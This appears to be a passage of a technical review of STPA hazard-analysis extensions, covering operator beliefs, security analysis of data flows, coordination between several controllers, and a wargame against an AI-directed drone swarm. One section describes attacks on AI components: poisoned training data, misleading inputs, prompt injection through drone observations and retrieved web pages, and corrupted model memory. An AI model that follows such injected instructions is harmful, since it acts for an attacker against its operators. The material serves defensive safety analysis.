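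In McDermott and Folds's diagram, a human controller sits above an automated one, as in an ordinary STPA control structure. Orders, rules, authority and contextual information enter the loop alongside feedback from displays and sensors. The human controller interprets these inputs, then either acts or sets actions for the next level down. If a controller near the top misreads an input, the error can therefore pass into the orders for the next controller, which may follow them perfectly. The two controllers may also work under different rules or interpret the same rules differently. Coordination problems are added when several controllers share authority at the same time.

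### A navigation example

To find the information flows, McDermott and Folds have the analyst ask five questions about each function in the system:

- What information does the operator need to perform this function?
- Where does that information come from?
- What actions does the function produce?
- Which function or component receives them?
- What other information can influence the action?

The analyst classifies each answer as feedback, a control action, a controlled process or some other input or output, adds it to the control structure, and moves to the next level of detail. The questions therefore help mainly with STPA's second step. The last question is the most likely to reveal a missing arrow, because it covers sources outside the function's intended inputs.

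The worked example is an automated driver that uses Waze, a navigation app that collects traffic reports from its users. One function changes the vehicle's route automatically, and it needs information about weather, traffic, construction and the vehicle's own condition. Other drivers report changes they observe on the road, and Waze uses their reports to adjust the possible routes. The function then sends a new route to the functions that navigate and control the vehicle. The person in the car can influence the result by giving different instructions.

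The last column of their table is headed "UCAs/Hazards", but its entries are losses or possible causes of UCAs. Driver injury and loss of the vehicle are losses, while lost or corrupted GPS data and incorrect or missing contextual data are possible causes of UCAs. An engineer who reads "corrupted GPS data" learns that an input could be wrong, but not what the vehicle must avoid doing. The table below rewrites the entry "incorrect or missing contextual data" in STPA's terms, using a flooded road as an example.

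| STPA term | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Driver injury |
| Hazard | The vehicle is on a road where it cannot travel safely |
| UCA | The rerouting software changes the route when the new route crosses a flooded road |
| Loss scenario | Water has just covered the road, and the drivers who saw it turned back without reporting it. The traffic data show no slow vehicles there, so the software's process model has the road open and clear. The software selects it as the fastest route |
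| Safety constraint | The software must not choose a road unless recent data show that vehicles have driven through it |

In this scenario, the GPS works and every report is true, so a check for corrupted data would find nothing. The error is that the software treated an absence of reports as evidence of an empty road. If the flood were on the vehicle's current route, the same missing report would lead to a different unsafe control action (UCA), because the software would fail to change a route that had become dangerous. Another scenario involves no UCA. The software could choose a safe detour in time, but a slow connection could deliver the instruction after the vehicle had passed the junction.

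The constraint could also make the software reject safe detours on quiet roads at night, where there may be no recent vehicles. If the current road is blocked, the vehicle may then have no route available. The analyst would have to examine this in a second pass, as with the plans that the drone fleet controller holds for review.

McDermott and Folds leave some points open in their table. They note that the function that updates the vehicle's navigation file needs default values, which could go wrong in the same way as those of TCAS. They also list intentionally misleading data feeds, which require the analyst to consider what an adversary could send.

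### How much detail to pass on

A controller can also receive too much information. McDermott and Folds propose six levels of detail, based on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant in time, space, relevance or probability. The wording of the levels below is simplified.

| Level | What the user receives | Waze example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim | The trip ended by 3 pm |
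| 2 | The main reason | The driver followed certain routes and traffic was normal |
| 3 | The justification | Waze reported an incident and the driver took another route |
| 4 | The basis of the justification | Other drivers' reports confirmed the decision |
| 5 | A full summary of the data | The underlying Waze model |
| 6 | All the data, including anomalies and rejected alternatives | All the traffic, route and user data |

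A user would normally see a high-level summary and open further levels when needed. For the drone operator, this could shorten each review and so reduce late approvals. But anomalies appear only at level 6, and an operator has little reason to look there if the summary seems fine. Designers would need a rule for moving dangerous anomalies up to the first level. McDermott and Folds put alerts about changing conditions at level 3, but they do not test whether users receive the right detail at the right time.

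In Harrington's account of attention, a new nurse who faces several alarms at once uses so much attention identifying them that little is left for working out what will happen to the patient. An experienced nurse may recognise the combination and have attention to spare. An extra alarm could therefore make the new nurse's mental model less accurate, even if the alarm is correct.

### How people form and update their beliefs

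In standard STPA, analysts ask why an operator's process model might be wrong but get limited help in answering. Megan France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, adds guidance on why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate to the operator at the time. With her extension, analysts ask how the operator chose the action, what the operator believed about the system, and how the operator came to believe it.

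Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a collaboration between General Motors and MIT, show how this works for a car that parks itself. Their example UCA is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and its computer does not react to an obstacle. They then look for three types of false belief:

- **The state of the system:** the driver thinks that the parking system is on when it is off.
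- **Its behaviour:** the driver thinks that the system will brake automatically.
- **The surroundings:** the driver does not know about the obstacle, or sees it but does not realise that the car will hit it.

The next step is to explain how the belief arose. If the parking system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change or noticed it without understanding it. A louder alert might help in the first case, but the second requires a clearer message. Green and colleagues also suggest considering whether people know that they lack information. A driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian is behind the car may check, while one who is wrongly certain that nobody is there has no reason to. By the same logic, a display that marks old data as out of date is safer than one that keeps showing the last known position.

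The driver may also understand the situation correctly and still not brake. They may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to react because they trust the automation.

Green and colleagues compared four versions of the system:

| What the car does | Driver UCAs | Computer UCAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
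| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Also shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Also detects and responds to objects | 44 | 28 | 72 |

Automating more of the task added unsafe control actions (UCAs) for the computer but removed few for the driver, and the most automated version had the most driver UCAs. The counts show that moving work to the computer leaves the driver with many decisions that depend on knowing what the computer is doing, though they don't measure how often accidents would happen.

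Automatic mode changes cause similar problems in aviation. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to stall recovery, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice had blocked an external speed probe, and the autopilot switched itself off. The flight control system kept working but changed to a mode without stall protection. A pilot who noticed only that the autopilot was off could raise the nose too far, expecting the system to prevent a stall.

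People who used the extension have also criticised it. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) studied truck drivers at a Dutch port. When a container terminal closes, road signs direct incoming trucks to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs and block the road outside the terminal. The analysis found 92 UCAs and more than 400 scenarios, including some in which signs and traffic controllers give drivers conflicting messages. The study derived 29 measures for the port from these findings.

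Phillips and colleagues found that France's three questions overlap, because what drivers believe depends partly on what they are trying to do. They also object to modelling a person as a controller that receives information and then acts on it, since people often act to get information. A driver who has seen the signs be wrong before may drive to the terminal to check whether it is open. Driving there is the unsafe control action (UCA) and also how the driver gets feedback. They suggest making clear to drivers that the holding area offers the earliest entry once the terminal reopens. Their evidence came from port documents and interviews with two representatives of port management, so the drivers' reasons are still hypotheses. They planned to interview people who work in the system, which would show whether drivers distrust the signs.

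## Data-flow analysis and deliberate tampering

A false touchdown signal leads to the same unsafe control action whether vibration or tampering caused it. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, used this overlap to extend STPA to deliberate attacks and called the result STPA-Sec (STPA for Security).

### Starting from losses

STPA-Sec begins with losses, whereas security analysts often begin by listing who might attack and how, then choose a defence against each threat. A team of security specialists, operations staff and experts in the field identifies the losses, then the vulnerable states that could lead to them. These vulnerabilities take the place of hazards. The team then draws the control structure and looks for insecure control actions, much as in ordinary STPA. At the fourth step, it considers deliberate acts as further causes in the loss scenarios.

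An STPA-Sec team studying the drone fleet would start with the failed mission and work down to the operator who approves an outdated plan. It would then look for ways someone could cause that approval. One way is to provoke so many changes of plan that the operator never finishes a review, which requires no access to the fleet's software. A team that started from a list of threats such as radio jamming and stolen passwords could easily overlook this.

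The argument for this order is that designers control their own system but not its attackers, whose methods keep changing. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2021) compares this approach to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. But a wall that stops ladders may not stop tunnels, so analysts still need some knowledge of attacks to judge whether a constraint will hold.

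In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) apply the losses-first approach to an AI data centre that must withstand a hostile state. They use goals and losses to guide design choices, and contrast this with threat-first work, which assesses choices after they are made.

### What a control diagram leaves out

Yu and colleagues argue that STPA-Sec does not address confidentiality well enough. In their example, a car receives software updates, and the main control actions are a request from an external tester and the car's response. Someone who secretly copies the data in transit changes neither, so an analyst who looks only for bad requests and responses would miss this threat.

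They also claim that STPA-Sec ignores the channels that carry commands. This claim is too strong, because the fourth step of STPA covers the path between a controller and its process. Their own STPA-Sec analysis includes a case where someone blocks a command on that path.

The larger gap is that the control structure does not show what happens to data before and after a controller uses them. For a car that its owner unlocks with a phone, the control structure has an arrow for "unlock", but it does not show where the system creates the digital key, which computers store or copy it, how software transforms it, or when anyone deletes it. If the owner sells the car and the key stays on the seller's phone, that phone can still send a correct unlock command, and the arrow is the same as before the sale.

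### Following the data

The same team had already proposed a remedy in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). The extension, STPA-DFSec, keeps the four steps of STPA but replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. The team demonstrated it on a Bluetooth digital key, which lets a driver lock and unlock a car by phone.

In the first step, analysts choose losses from a general list: harm to life, physical property, non-physical property such as reputation, and the environment. They then look for vulnerabilities under three headings from information security. Confidentiality means that data stay secret, integrity that nobody alters them without permission, and availability that the system works when needed. For the key, the 2021 version gives one vulnerability for each:

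- **Integrity:** an invalid user can control the doors without a valid user noticing.
- **Availability:** a valid user cannot control the doors.
- **Confidentiality:** sensitive information leaks.

Each vulnerability leads to two constraints, one to prevent it and one to detect or repair it. The analysis covers only two kinds of loss: the car with its contents, and the manufacturer's reputation and intellectual property. A leak of the owner's personal data therefore counts as a loss only if it harms the manufacturer.

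In the second step, analysts divide each component into functions and draw arrows for the data that pass between them. The components here are the phone, a cloud server, the door controller, the user and the manufacturer. Each function uses an algorithm to turn inputs into outputs. Data travel between components over physical channels, such as a radio link, and within a component over logical channels, such as a shared variable.

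Yu and colleagues list common functions, including processing, sending, receiving, checking, encrypting and signing data. Analysts can add others, and would need to add storing, copying and deleting, which have no separate entries. Otherwise, the key on the old phone could be missing from this diagram too.

In the third step, analysts look for insecure function behaviours, the counterpart of UCAs. They apply three guide phrases to each function: it is not executed, it is executed, or it is executed but exceeds its time limit. "Executed" covers a function that runs under bad conditions, for example with a false input or in a way that leaks data.

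In the fourth step, they look for causes in five places: the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, its computing resources and its links. The table shows the result for one function, in which the phone encrypts data with the server's public key. Anyone may encrypt a message with this key, but only the server should be able to read the message.

| Insecure behaviour | Loss scenario | Source of the cause |
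|---|---|---|
| The phone does not encrypt the data but reports that it has | Something bypasses the function and returns a false "OK" | Environment |
| The phone encrypts the data with a forged key | Someone has replaced the valid key | Environment |
| The phone uses a malicious algorithm | An attacker has modified the algorithm | Function itself |
| Encryption takes too long, and the task aborts | An attacker has modified the algorithm so that it needs more computing power | Function itself |
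| | The input is too long, and nothing detects this | Environment |
| | Something else is maliciously occupying the processor | Environment |

Engineers turn the scenarios into constraints as in ordinary STPA. Yu, Wagner and Luo's companion analysis of car diagnostics and software updates, *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), derives two constraints from a bypassed data check: nothing may bypass the check, and if something does, the system must detect it and abort.

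That analysis produced 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the analysts divide the system. For example, an attacker who occupies computing resources appears three times, once each for checking data, transforming them and carrying out the requested service. Listing each place separately helps the engineer responsible for it, but all three entries describe the same attack.

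### The digital key under both methods

The team also analysed the digital key with plain STPA-Sec, using the same losses and vulnerabilities. The worked examples in the 2021 version give these counts:

| | Plain STPA-Sec | Data-flow extension |
|---|---|---|
| Item examined | Control action: the phone registers with the server | Function: the phone encrypts data with the server's public key |
| Insecure actions or behaviours | 2 | 4 |
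| Loss scenarios | 7 | 6 |

The counts do not show which method is better, because the items counted differ in scope. Registering requires several functions, including encryption, which other control actions also use. One STPA-Sec scenario, "the phone's software is modified maliciously", corresponds to three scenarios in the extension: the bypassed function, the replaced key and the modified algorithm.

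In the 2020 version, the team made the stronger claims that every STPA-Sec scenario had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis and that the data-flow analysis found additional scenarios. Their example was a delay caused by an attacker who occupies computing resources, which they said STPA-Sec could not identify. But their STPA-Sec analysis already included a late action caused by a modified algorithm that needs more time. An analyst asking why a controller is slow could also think of a busy processor. The extension's advantage is that a guide phrase prompts the analyst to ask that question.

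The extension can also lose detail when an STPA-Sec scenario does have a counterpart. In one STPA-Sec scenario, someone alters the phone's interface so that the user sends the wrong command. In another, the phone shows the car's state incorrectly. Both correspond to the same data-flow scenario, in which someone deceives a valid user into using invalid or incorrect data. A designer would want to keep the two separate, because the first requires protecting the interface and the second requires a trustworthy report from the car.

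Even the argument about confidentiality is only partly supported. Because the analysts had already listed leaks as a vulnerability, the plain STPA-Sec analysis was able to find that the phone could register successfully while leaking the account name and password. Leaks that involve no control action, such as a forgotten copy on a server, are a stronger reason to draw data flows.

By 2021 the team had dropped both strong claims. They called the key a toy example and the extension a complement to STPA-Sec. They recommended the extension to people who design the technical structure, and plain STPA-Sec to those who decide what the system should do. The same people did both analyses, so ideas from one could have shaped the other. The team planned trials with separate groups. The extension also requires knowledge of how the system processes data, which designers may lack early on, and it does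 not rank the scenarios it produces.

### Guide words for flows

Engineers had guide words for software flows long before STPA-DFSec. Techniques that adapt HAZOP to software commonly use omission, commission, early, late and wrong value. The table gives illustrative examples of each for the digital key.

| Older guide word | Example | Nearest phrase in the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The unlock message never leaves the phone | Not executed |
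| Commission | The phone sends an unlock message that nobody requested | Executed |
| Early | The server grants access before it has checked the account | No clear match |
| Late | The unlock message arrives after the connection has timed out | Executed but exceeds its time limit |
| Wrong value | The message names the wrong car | Executed, with incorrect input or a bad algorithm |
| No match | The right message arrives on time, but a stranger reads it too | Executed, with a risk of leakage |

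The last row is the extension's main addition. The older words describe how a flow can differ from what its recipient should get, so they don't cover eavesdropping, which doesn't change what the recipient gets.

Yu and colleagues' third phrase is weak on timing. They derive it from STPA's "too early, too late, out of order" and "stopped too soon, applied too long", but exceeding a time limit covers only lateness. It misses errors of order, which matter a great deal in security. For example, a permission may be correct in content and well within its time limit but arrive before the check it depends on. Analysts could use STPA's original wording for timing and order and add a separate question about who else can read the data.

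### Where attacks on learned components enter

A learned component gets its behaviour from training data rather than written rules, which gives attackers more places to interfere. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, name poisoned training data, physical patterns that cause classification errors, and malicious prompts in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. Each enters the control loop at a different point. The examples below are for a drone swarm that guards a base.

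| Attack | Where it enters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The learned component itself, before it enters service | The vision model misclassifies an accurate image because it has learned a false pattern |
| Altered input | The feedback path, during operation | The vision model misclassifies a scene that someone has arranged to mislead it |
| Injected instruction | A data channel whose contents the controller treats as a command | The software directing the drones follows text from its surroundings as if the operator had sent it |

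Poisoned training data can cause errors even when every information flow in the operating loop works correctly. For example, a model can misinterpret an accurate camera image sent over a secure link. The analyst therefore has to include the process that produced the model. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) does this for a language-processing system by drawing the input data, the training and the removal of bad inputs as a separate loop. The analyst can then identify UCAs by people or programs in that loop, such as accepting data from a source that nobody has checked.

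Deliberately altered inputs resemble the signals misread in an accident. If someone alters the scene in front of a camera, encrypting the camera's link would not help, because the link would accurately transmit the altered scene. Constraints have to apply before or after the link in the control loop, for example by requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

Injected instructions blur the distinction between feedback and control. In the diagram, only the operator has authority over the software that directs the drones, and the drones' observations are feedback. A language model receives both the operator's commands and the drones' observations as input, and may follow instructions in either. In effect, the attacker adds a control arrow that is not in the diagram. SEI's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2025) warns that even organisations that run a language model on their own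 machines face this risk, because the model's searches can retrieve hostile prompts left on the internet.

Storage can prolong the effects of any of these attacks. One attack in the wargame described below uses false alarms to corrupt a language model's memory. The false information would remain in the process model after the alarms stopped. A data-flow diagram with a storage function would show this stored information, which a control diagram limited to current messages would omit.

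### A wargame with a drone swarm

Walsh and colleagues tested STPA-Sec by having one team defend a system and another attack it. They wanted to improve on earlier attack exercises on generative AI, which SEI research had found focused too much on the model alone and had too little connection to real harm. In their scenario, one operator supervises a swarm of drones that watches a base's perimeter. The operator states an intent, an AI agent turns it into mission commands, and a computer-vision model looks for intruders.

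The defending (blue) team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking (red) team used a modified form without full knowledge of the design. It worked out the responsibilities any such system must have, including planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising events worth reporting. All five it identified existed in the blue team's system, so keeping the control structure secret would have given this system little protection.

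The blue and red teams named the same four losses but numbered them differently. The blue team listed loss of life or injury first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team listed loss of sensitive information first and loss of the mission to defend the base second. The red team also identified a hazard that the blue team had missed, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

Three attacks aimed at the same UCA, in which a drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present:

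- **Disguise:** intruders pass as friendly forces. Blue had a separate system for identifying its own people, and the attack failed.
- **Altered appearance:** intruders use patterns that confuse the vision model. Blue had considered countermeasures, but only practical tests could establish whether they would work.
- **Distraction:** ambiguous signs elsewhere draw the drone off its route. Blue had no protection, and the attack succeeded.

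The distraction exploits intended behaviour, since the drone is supposed to investigate ambiguous signs. It works even if the drone's vision model is entirely accurate, so an exercise that only tried to fool the model would have missed this attack.

The red team identified 21 attacks:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 | 1 |
| Had the blue team anticipated it? | 10 | 11 |
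| Did it succeed at least partly? | 10 | 11 |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but the figures only partly support this, since the blue team missed just over half of the attacks. No team in the exercise defended the same system with another method, so the result cannot show whether STPA-Sec did better than the alternatives. Because success here means success in a wargame, it can identify protections that need testing but not how likely an attack is to work against real drones.

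### Can safety and security share one analysis?

Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. Much of an STPA analysis of accidents also applies to attacks. If a drone doesn't alert anyone to an intruder, the hazard is the same whether fog or a disguise hid the person. A limit on how often plans can change protects the operator from both an overactive planner and someone who deliberately provokes changes. STPA's worst-case assumption also suits security, because analysts never dismiss a scenario for requiring an unlikely coincidence, which an attacker may be able to arrange.

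An analysis of security alone can omit safety losses. The digital-key study excluded random hardware failures and development errors, and it linked a valid user's inability to control the doors only to the manufacturer's reputation and intellectual property. A safety analyst would also consider a passenger trapped in a hot car or after a crash. Safety and security can also conflict. A lock that resists thieves may keep out rescuers. Encryption protects a command but takes time, and in the study slow encryption could abort the task. Analysts who use one set of losses and one control structure for both safety and security are more likely to notice such conflicts before the design is fixed.

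An adaptive adversary changes the choice of remedies more than it changes the list of UCAs. A second sensor helps against random faults if the two sensors seldom fail together, but an attacker can try to deceive both. An attacker can also get past smoothing, which removes random noise from a signal, by keeping each false value small enough to pass. Unlike random faults, an attacker can respond to a new defence by looking for a way around it.

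Attackers can use even a safety measure to control a vehicle. In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues analysed a mixed fleet of surface, underwater and aerial vehicles that had no collision avoidance of their own. Their requirements include a preset plan for each vehicle to follow if it loses communication for too long. The plan is sensible when the loss is accidental, but an attacker who can cut the link can decide when the vehicle starts following it. The wargame's red team listed a similar attack, in which disrupting the drones' sensors triggers their fail-safes.

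Dghaym and colleagues handle safety and security in one process, first analysing the control actions for hazards and then modelling an adversary to derive further security requirements. They add both sets of requirements to a mathematical model to check that the requirements are consistent, and repeat the process as the design changes. For the preset plan, the adversary step would mean working out where each vehicle goes when its link drops and what an attacker waiting there could do.

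## Unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers

In a mixed fleet, each vehicle's preset plan for lost communication can be safe on its own but dangerous in combination with another's. If an underwater vehicle surfaces while a boat heads back to harbour, the two may collide even though both follow their plans correctly. Standard STPA examines one controller's actions at a time, so an analyst could accept each plan without comparing the two. Researchers at MIT have extended the method to look for unsafe combinations of control actions (UCCAs), which are sets of actions by several controllers that are hazardous together, even if each action alone would be safe.

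### Two aircraft on a collision course

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying towards each other. Before they meet, each can climb or descend by 600 feet. The hazard is that they pass each other with less than 500 feet of vertical separation. Whether A can safely climb depends on what B does.

Each of the two aircraft can perform or omit two actions, climbing and descending, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In seven of them, at least one aircraft climbs and descends at once, which is impossible. The table shows the other nine, with the vertical distance between the aircraft when they meet.

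| A | B | Both start at the same altitude | A starts 600 feet above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 0 feet: unsafe | 600 feet: safe |
| Holds | Climbs | 600 feet: safe | 0 feet: unsafe |
| Holds | Descends | 600 feet: safe | 1,200 feet: safe |
| Climbs | Holds | 600 feet: safe | 1,200 feet: safe |
| Climbs | Climbs | 0 feet: unsafe | 600 feet: safe |
| Climbs | Descends | 1,200 feet: safe | 1,800 feet: safe |
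| Descends | Holds | 600 feet: safe | 0 feet: unsafe |
| Descends | Climbs | 1,200 feet: safe | 600 feet, after crossing: unsafe |
| Descends | Descends | 0 feet: unsafe | 600 feet: safe |

When aircraft A and B start at the same altitude, three combinations are unsafe: neither acts, both climb, or both descend. If A starts 600 feet higher, all three become safe and three others become unsafe. In one of these, A descends while B climbs. They would end up 600 feet apart, but they pass through the same altitude halfway through the manoeuvre, and a worst-case analysis must allow for a collision at that moment. A UCCA, like a UCA, therefore needs a stated context, which here includes the starting altitudes.

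Ordinary STPA can express the same problem. An analyst could write "A climbs when B is climbing from the same altitude", or add B's action as a variable in one of Thomas's context tables. But the analyst has to think of doing so, and the resulting constraint, that A must not climb when B is climbing, applies only to A. Even if B had a matching constraint, two aircraft that started to climb at the same moment would both have to stop, and both might then descend. The pair needs a joint constraint, such as a rule that one aircraft chooses a direction and the other must not choose the same one.

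Removing the seven "impossible" combinations is also questionable. An aircraft can't climb and descend at once, but its crew can receive both commands, for example "climb" from the collision-avoidance equipment and "descend" from air traffic control. If the analysis is about commands rather than movements, the analyst should keep those rows.

### What coordination requires

*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) presents an early extension that uses the UCAs found by STPA to identify possible conflicts of this kind between controllers in the same car. Placke tried it on three driver-assistance systems and found conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road. Manufacturers often develop such features separately, so each can meet its own requirements before anyone installs them in one vehicle.

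After finding a conflict, the analyst still has to explain why the controllers failed to avoid it. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Kip Johnson (2017) argues that when decisions are interdependent, safety depends partly on how well the decision-makers coordinate. His method, STPA-Coordination, adds steps to STPA for working out how poor coordination leads to unsafe control. The analyst considers four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

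An analyst can turn each element into a loss scenario by supposing it is missing. The illustrative scenarios below all lead to the same UCCA, in which both aircraft climb from the same altitude.

| Missing element | Loss scenario | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Both aircraft may choose a direction, and no rule makes either of them give way | A rule that decides which aircraft chooses first |
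| Communication | A reports its climb, but the message arrives after B has also begun to climb | An earlier message, or a wait for confirmation |
| Predictability | B expects A to hold its altitude, as it always has, but new software makes A climb | Notice of changes in how A behaves |
| Common understanding | A sends "going above", meaning itself, and B reads it as an instruction to climb | A message format that names the aircraft |

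A faster radio would help only with the late message. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in their presentation *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination is not the same as communication. Suppose the two aircraft each announce a climb, and each immediately receives and understands the other's message. Both detect the conflict and switch to descending, announce that, and switch back. They keep switching because, although their communication is perfect, they have no rule for deciding which one gives way.

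Johnson tried STPA-Coordination on a plan to bring drones into military and civil flight operations. It gave additional insight into hazardous coordination and how to address it, compared with the official hazard analysis and requirements. He also extended CAST, the companion method for past accidents, and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident in Iraq involving the US Patriot missile system. He reports that it improved on the official investigations in identifying influences on the accident and generating recommendations. He calls the results promising, which seems a fair description given that he designed the method and analysed only two cases.

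### Describing a team of controllers

The drone operator in the earlier analysis mostly supervises. Members of a human crew also take over one another's tasks, change roles, and notice what a colleague has missed. Designers want machines to work with people and other machines in similar ways. Kopeikin and colleagues developed a framework to describe such teams, and *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) builds on it with another extension, STPA-Teaming.

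The framework first describes how an interaction is structured, using seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible forms |
|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two humans, a human and a machine, or two machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected |
| Information exchange | Sending messages, observing each other, or predicting each other without either |
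| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, changing or improvised |
| Origins | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in operation |

These dimensions affect which remedies are realistic. If one company designs both aircraft, it can build in a rule about which one gives way. Aircraft from different makers that meet for the first time in the air can follow such a rule only if both makers adopted it beforehand. If the aircraft can't exchange messages, each has to infer the other's intention from its movement, and that intention may not be clear until both have committed to a direction.

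The framework then lists nine dynamics, meaning ways in which controllers work together or change how they do so. The examples are illustrative.

| Dynamic | Example in a drone fleet |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Two operators keep their understanding of the mission consistent |
| Lateral coordination | Two drones settle which passes first, though neither can command the other |
| Mutually closing control loops | One operator steers a drone while another watches its position and reports back |
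| Shared authority | Either of two operators can order the same drone to land |
| Transfer of authority | One crew hands a drone over to another |
| Dynamic authority | The fleet controller may change routes by itself only while the operator is busy |
| Dynamic hierarchy | A drone that was following another becomes the leader |
| Dynamic membership | A replacement drone joins during the mission |
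| Dynamic connectivity | Drones lose and regain contact as they fly behind a hill |

The analyst adds these dynamics to the control structure in the second step of STPA. Each controller's process model then has to cover its collaborators as well as the process, the other controllers and the environment. The diagram also needs arrows for messages and observations between team members. If the diagram showed two operators only as separate boxes above the same drone, the analyst could easily miss that each relies on the other to watch the battery.

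### Counting the combinations

STPA-Teaming changes the third step of STPA most. If n controllers each have m possible actions, the team has nm decisions to provide or withhold an action, which gives 2^(nm) combinations. Two controllers with two actions each have 2^4 = 16 combinations, while ten drones with two actions each have 2^20 = 1,048,576.

These totals are for a single context. With ten two-valued context variables, the 512 combinations for three controllers become 524,288 cases to judge.

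The table of combinations for two controllers, c1 and c2, and two actions, u1 and u2, starts as follows, where ¬ means that the controller does not provide the action.

| Row | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬u1, ¬u2 | ¬u1, ¬u2 |
| 2 | ¬u1, ¬u2 | ¬u1, u2 |
| 3 | ¬u1, ¬u2 | u1, ¬u2 |
| … | … | … |
| 16 | u1, u2 | u1, u2 |

For each row, the analyst looks for a context in which the combination would lead to a hazard. In the aircraft example, row 1 is unsafe when both aircraft are at the same altitude.

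Kopeikin's procedure is meant to find four kinds of problem with authority in a team. In the following illustrations, two operators share a fleet of drones:

- **Gap:** a drone's battery is low, and each operator leaves it to the other to recall the drone.
- **Overlap:** both operators send a drone to look at the same building, and the drones converge on it.
- **Transfer:** the first operator gives up control of a drone before the second has taken it.
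- **Mismatch:** one operator can see an obstacle, but only the other has authority to change the drone's route.

A gap is easy to miss when analyzing one controller at a time. An analyst might reasonably dismiss "The first operator does not recall the drone" because it is harmless if the second operator does, and then dismiss the matching entry for the second operator for the same reason. The hazard arises only when neither operator recalls the drone (row 1 of the table).

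### Starts and ends

Providing and withholding cover only the first two UCA types. For timing and duration, the analyst compares when one controller starts or ends an action with when the other does. Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings for two controllers and two actions. In each, c1 starts or ends one action before c2 starts or ends the other. There are two ways to divide the actions between the controllers, and each controller can be either starting or ending its action, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

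Suppose that one drone relieves another on patrol around a base. Controller c1 directs drone 1 and c2 directs drone 2, while u1 and u2 are their patrols. Two of the orderings are:

- **c1 ends u1 before c2 starts u2:** drone 1 leaves before drone 2 arrives, so nobody is watching the perimeter.
- **c1 starts u1 before c2 ends u2:** drone 1 arrives while drone 2 is still patrolling, so they could collide.

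A designer can't simply forbid both a gap in coverage and an overlap, because the drones would then have to swap places at exactly the same instant. It is probably better to allow the overlap and send the relieving drone in at a different altitude. The analyst would not see this trade-off from an entry like "drone 1 stops patrolling too soon", because "too soon" depends on when drone 2 arrives.

If the controllers are interchangeable, the analyst doesn't need to repeat the eight orderings with c2 acting first. If one is a person and the other a program, the reverse order may be a different problem. For example, a program starting to brake before the driver stops accelerating differs from a driver starting to brake before the program stops accelerating.

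### Limiting the growth by abstraction

Half a million cases are too many to judge by hand. Kopeikin handles the growth in combinations with an algorithm that works at different levels of abstraction and automates part of the search. The general idea is to judge broad groups of combinations first and to examine the combinations within a group only where the details matter.

The following is a simplified illustration of that idea, not the algorithm itself. For three controllers with three actions each, the analyst could first treat the team as one controller and ask only whether anyone provides each action. This gives 2^3 = 8 groups in place of 512 combinations. If nobody provides a given action, there is only one way for that to happen. If at least one of the three controllers provides it, there are seven ways. The groups therefore have very different sizes:

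| Actions that someone on the team provides | Number of groups | Combinations in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Two | 3 | 49 | 147 |
| All three | 1 | 343 | 343 |

If providing all three actions is hazardous no matter which controllers provide them, one judgement covers 343 of the 512 combinations. The analyst has to split this group of 343 if it matters which controllers act or how many do.

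With the two aircraft, this approach saves no work. There are four groups at the team level: neither aircraft changes altitude, at least one climbs and neither descends, at least one descends and neither climbs, or one climbs and the other descends. The second group includes one aircraft climbing, which is safe at equal altitudes, and both climbing, which is not. The analyst therefore has to judge its three combinations separately, and do the same for the third group. That takes four judgements about groups and six about individual combinations, whereas judging every combination directly would take nine. Abstraction saves work only in larger teams, and only if many groups are entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

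A bad grouping could also hide a hazard. For example, an analyst who takes "someone climbs" to mean that one aircraft gets out of the way might mark the whole group as safe.

### From an unsafe combination to its causes

Once the analyst has a UCCA, the fourth step is to explain how it could arise. Kopeikin and colleagues divide this into four stages. An illustrative analysis of the two aircraft that both climb might go as follows:

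1. **Reason about what each controller could be doing internally.** Each collision-avoidance program may have calculated that climbing is the quickest way out.
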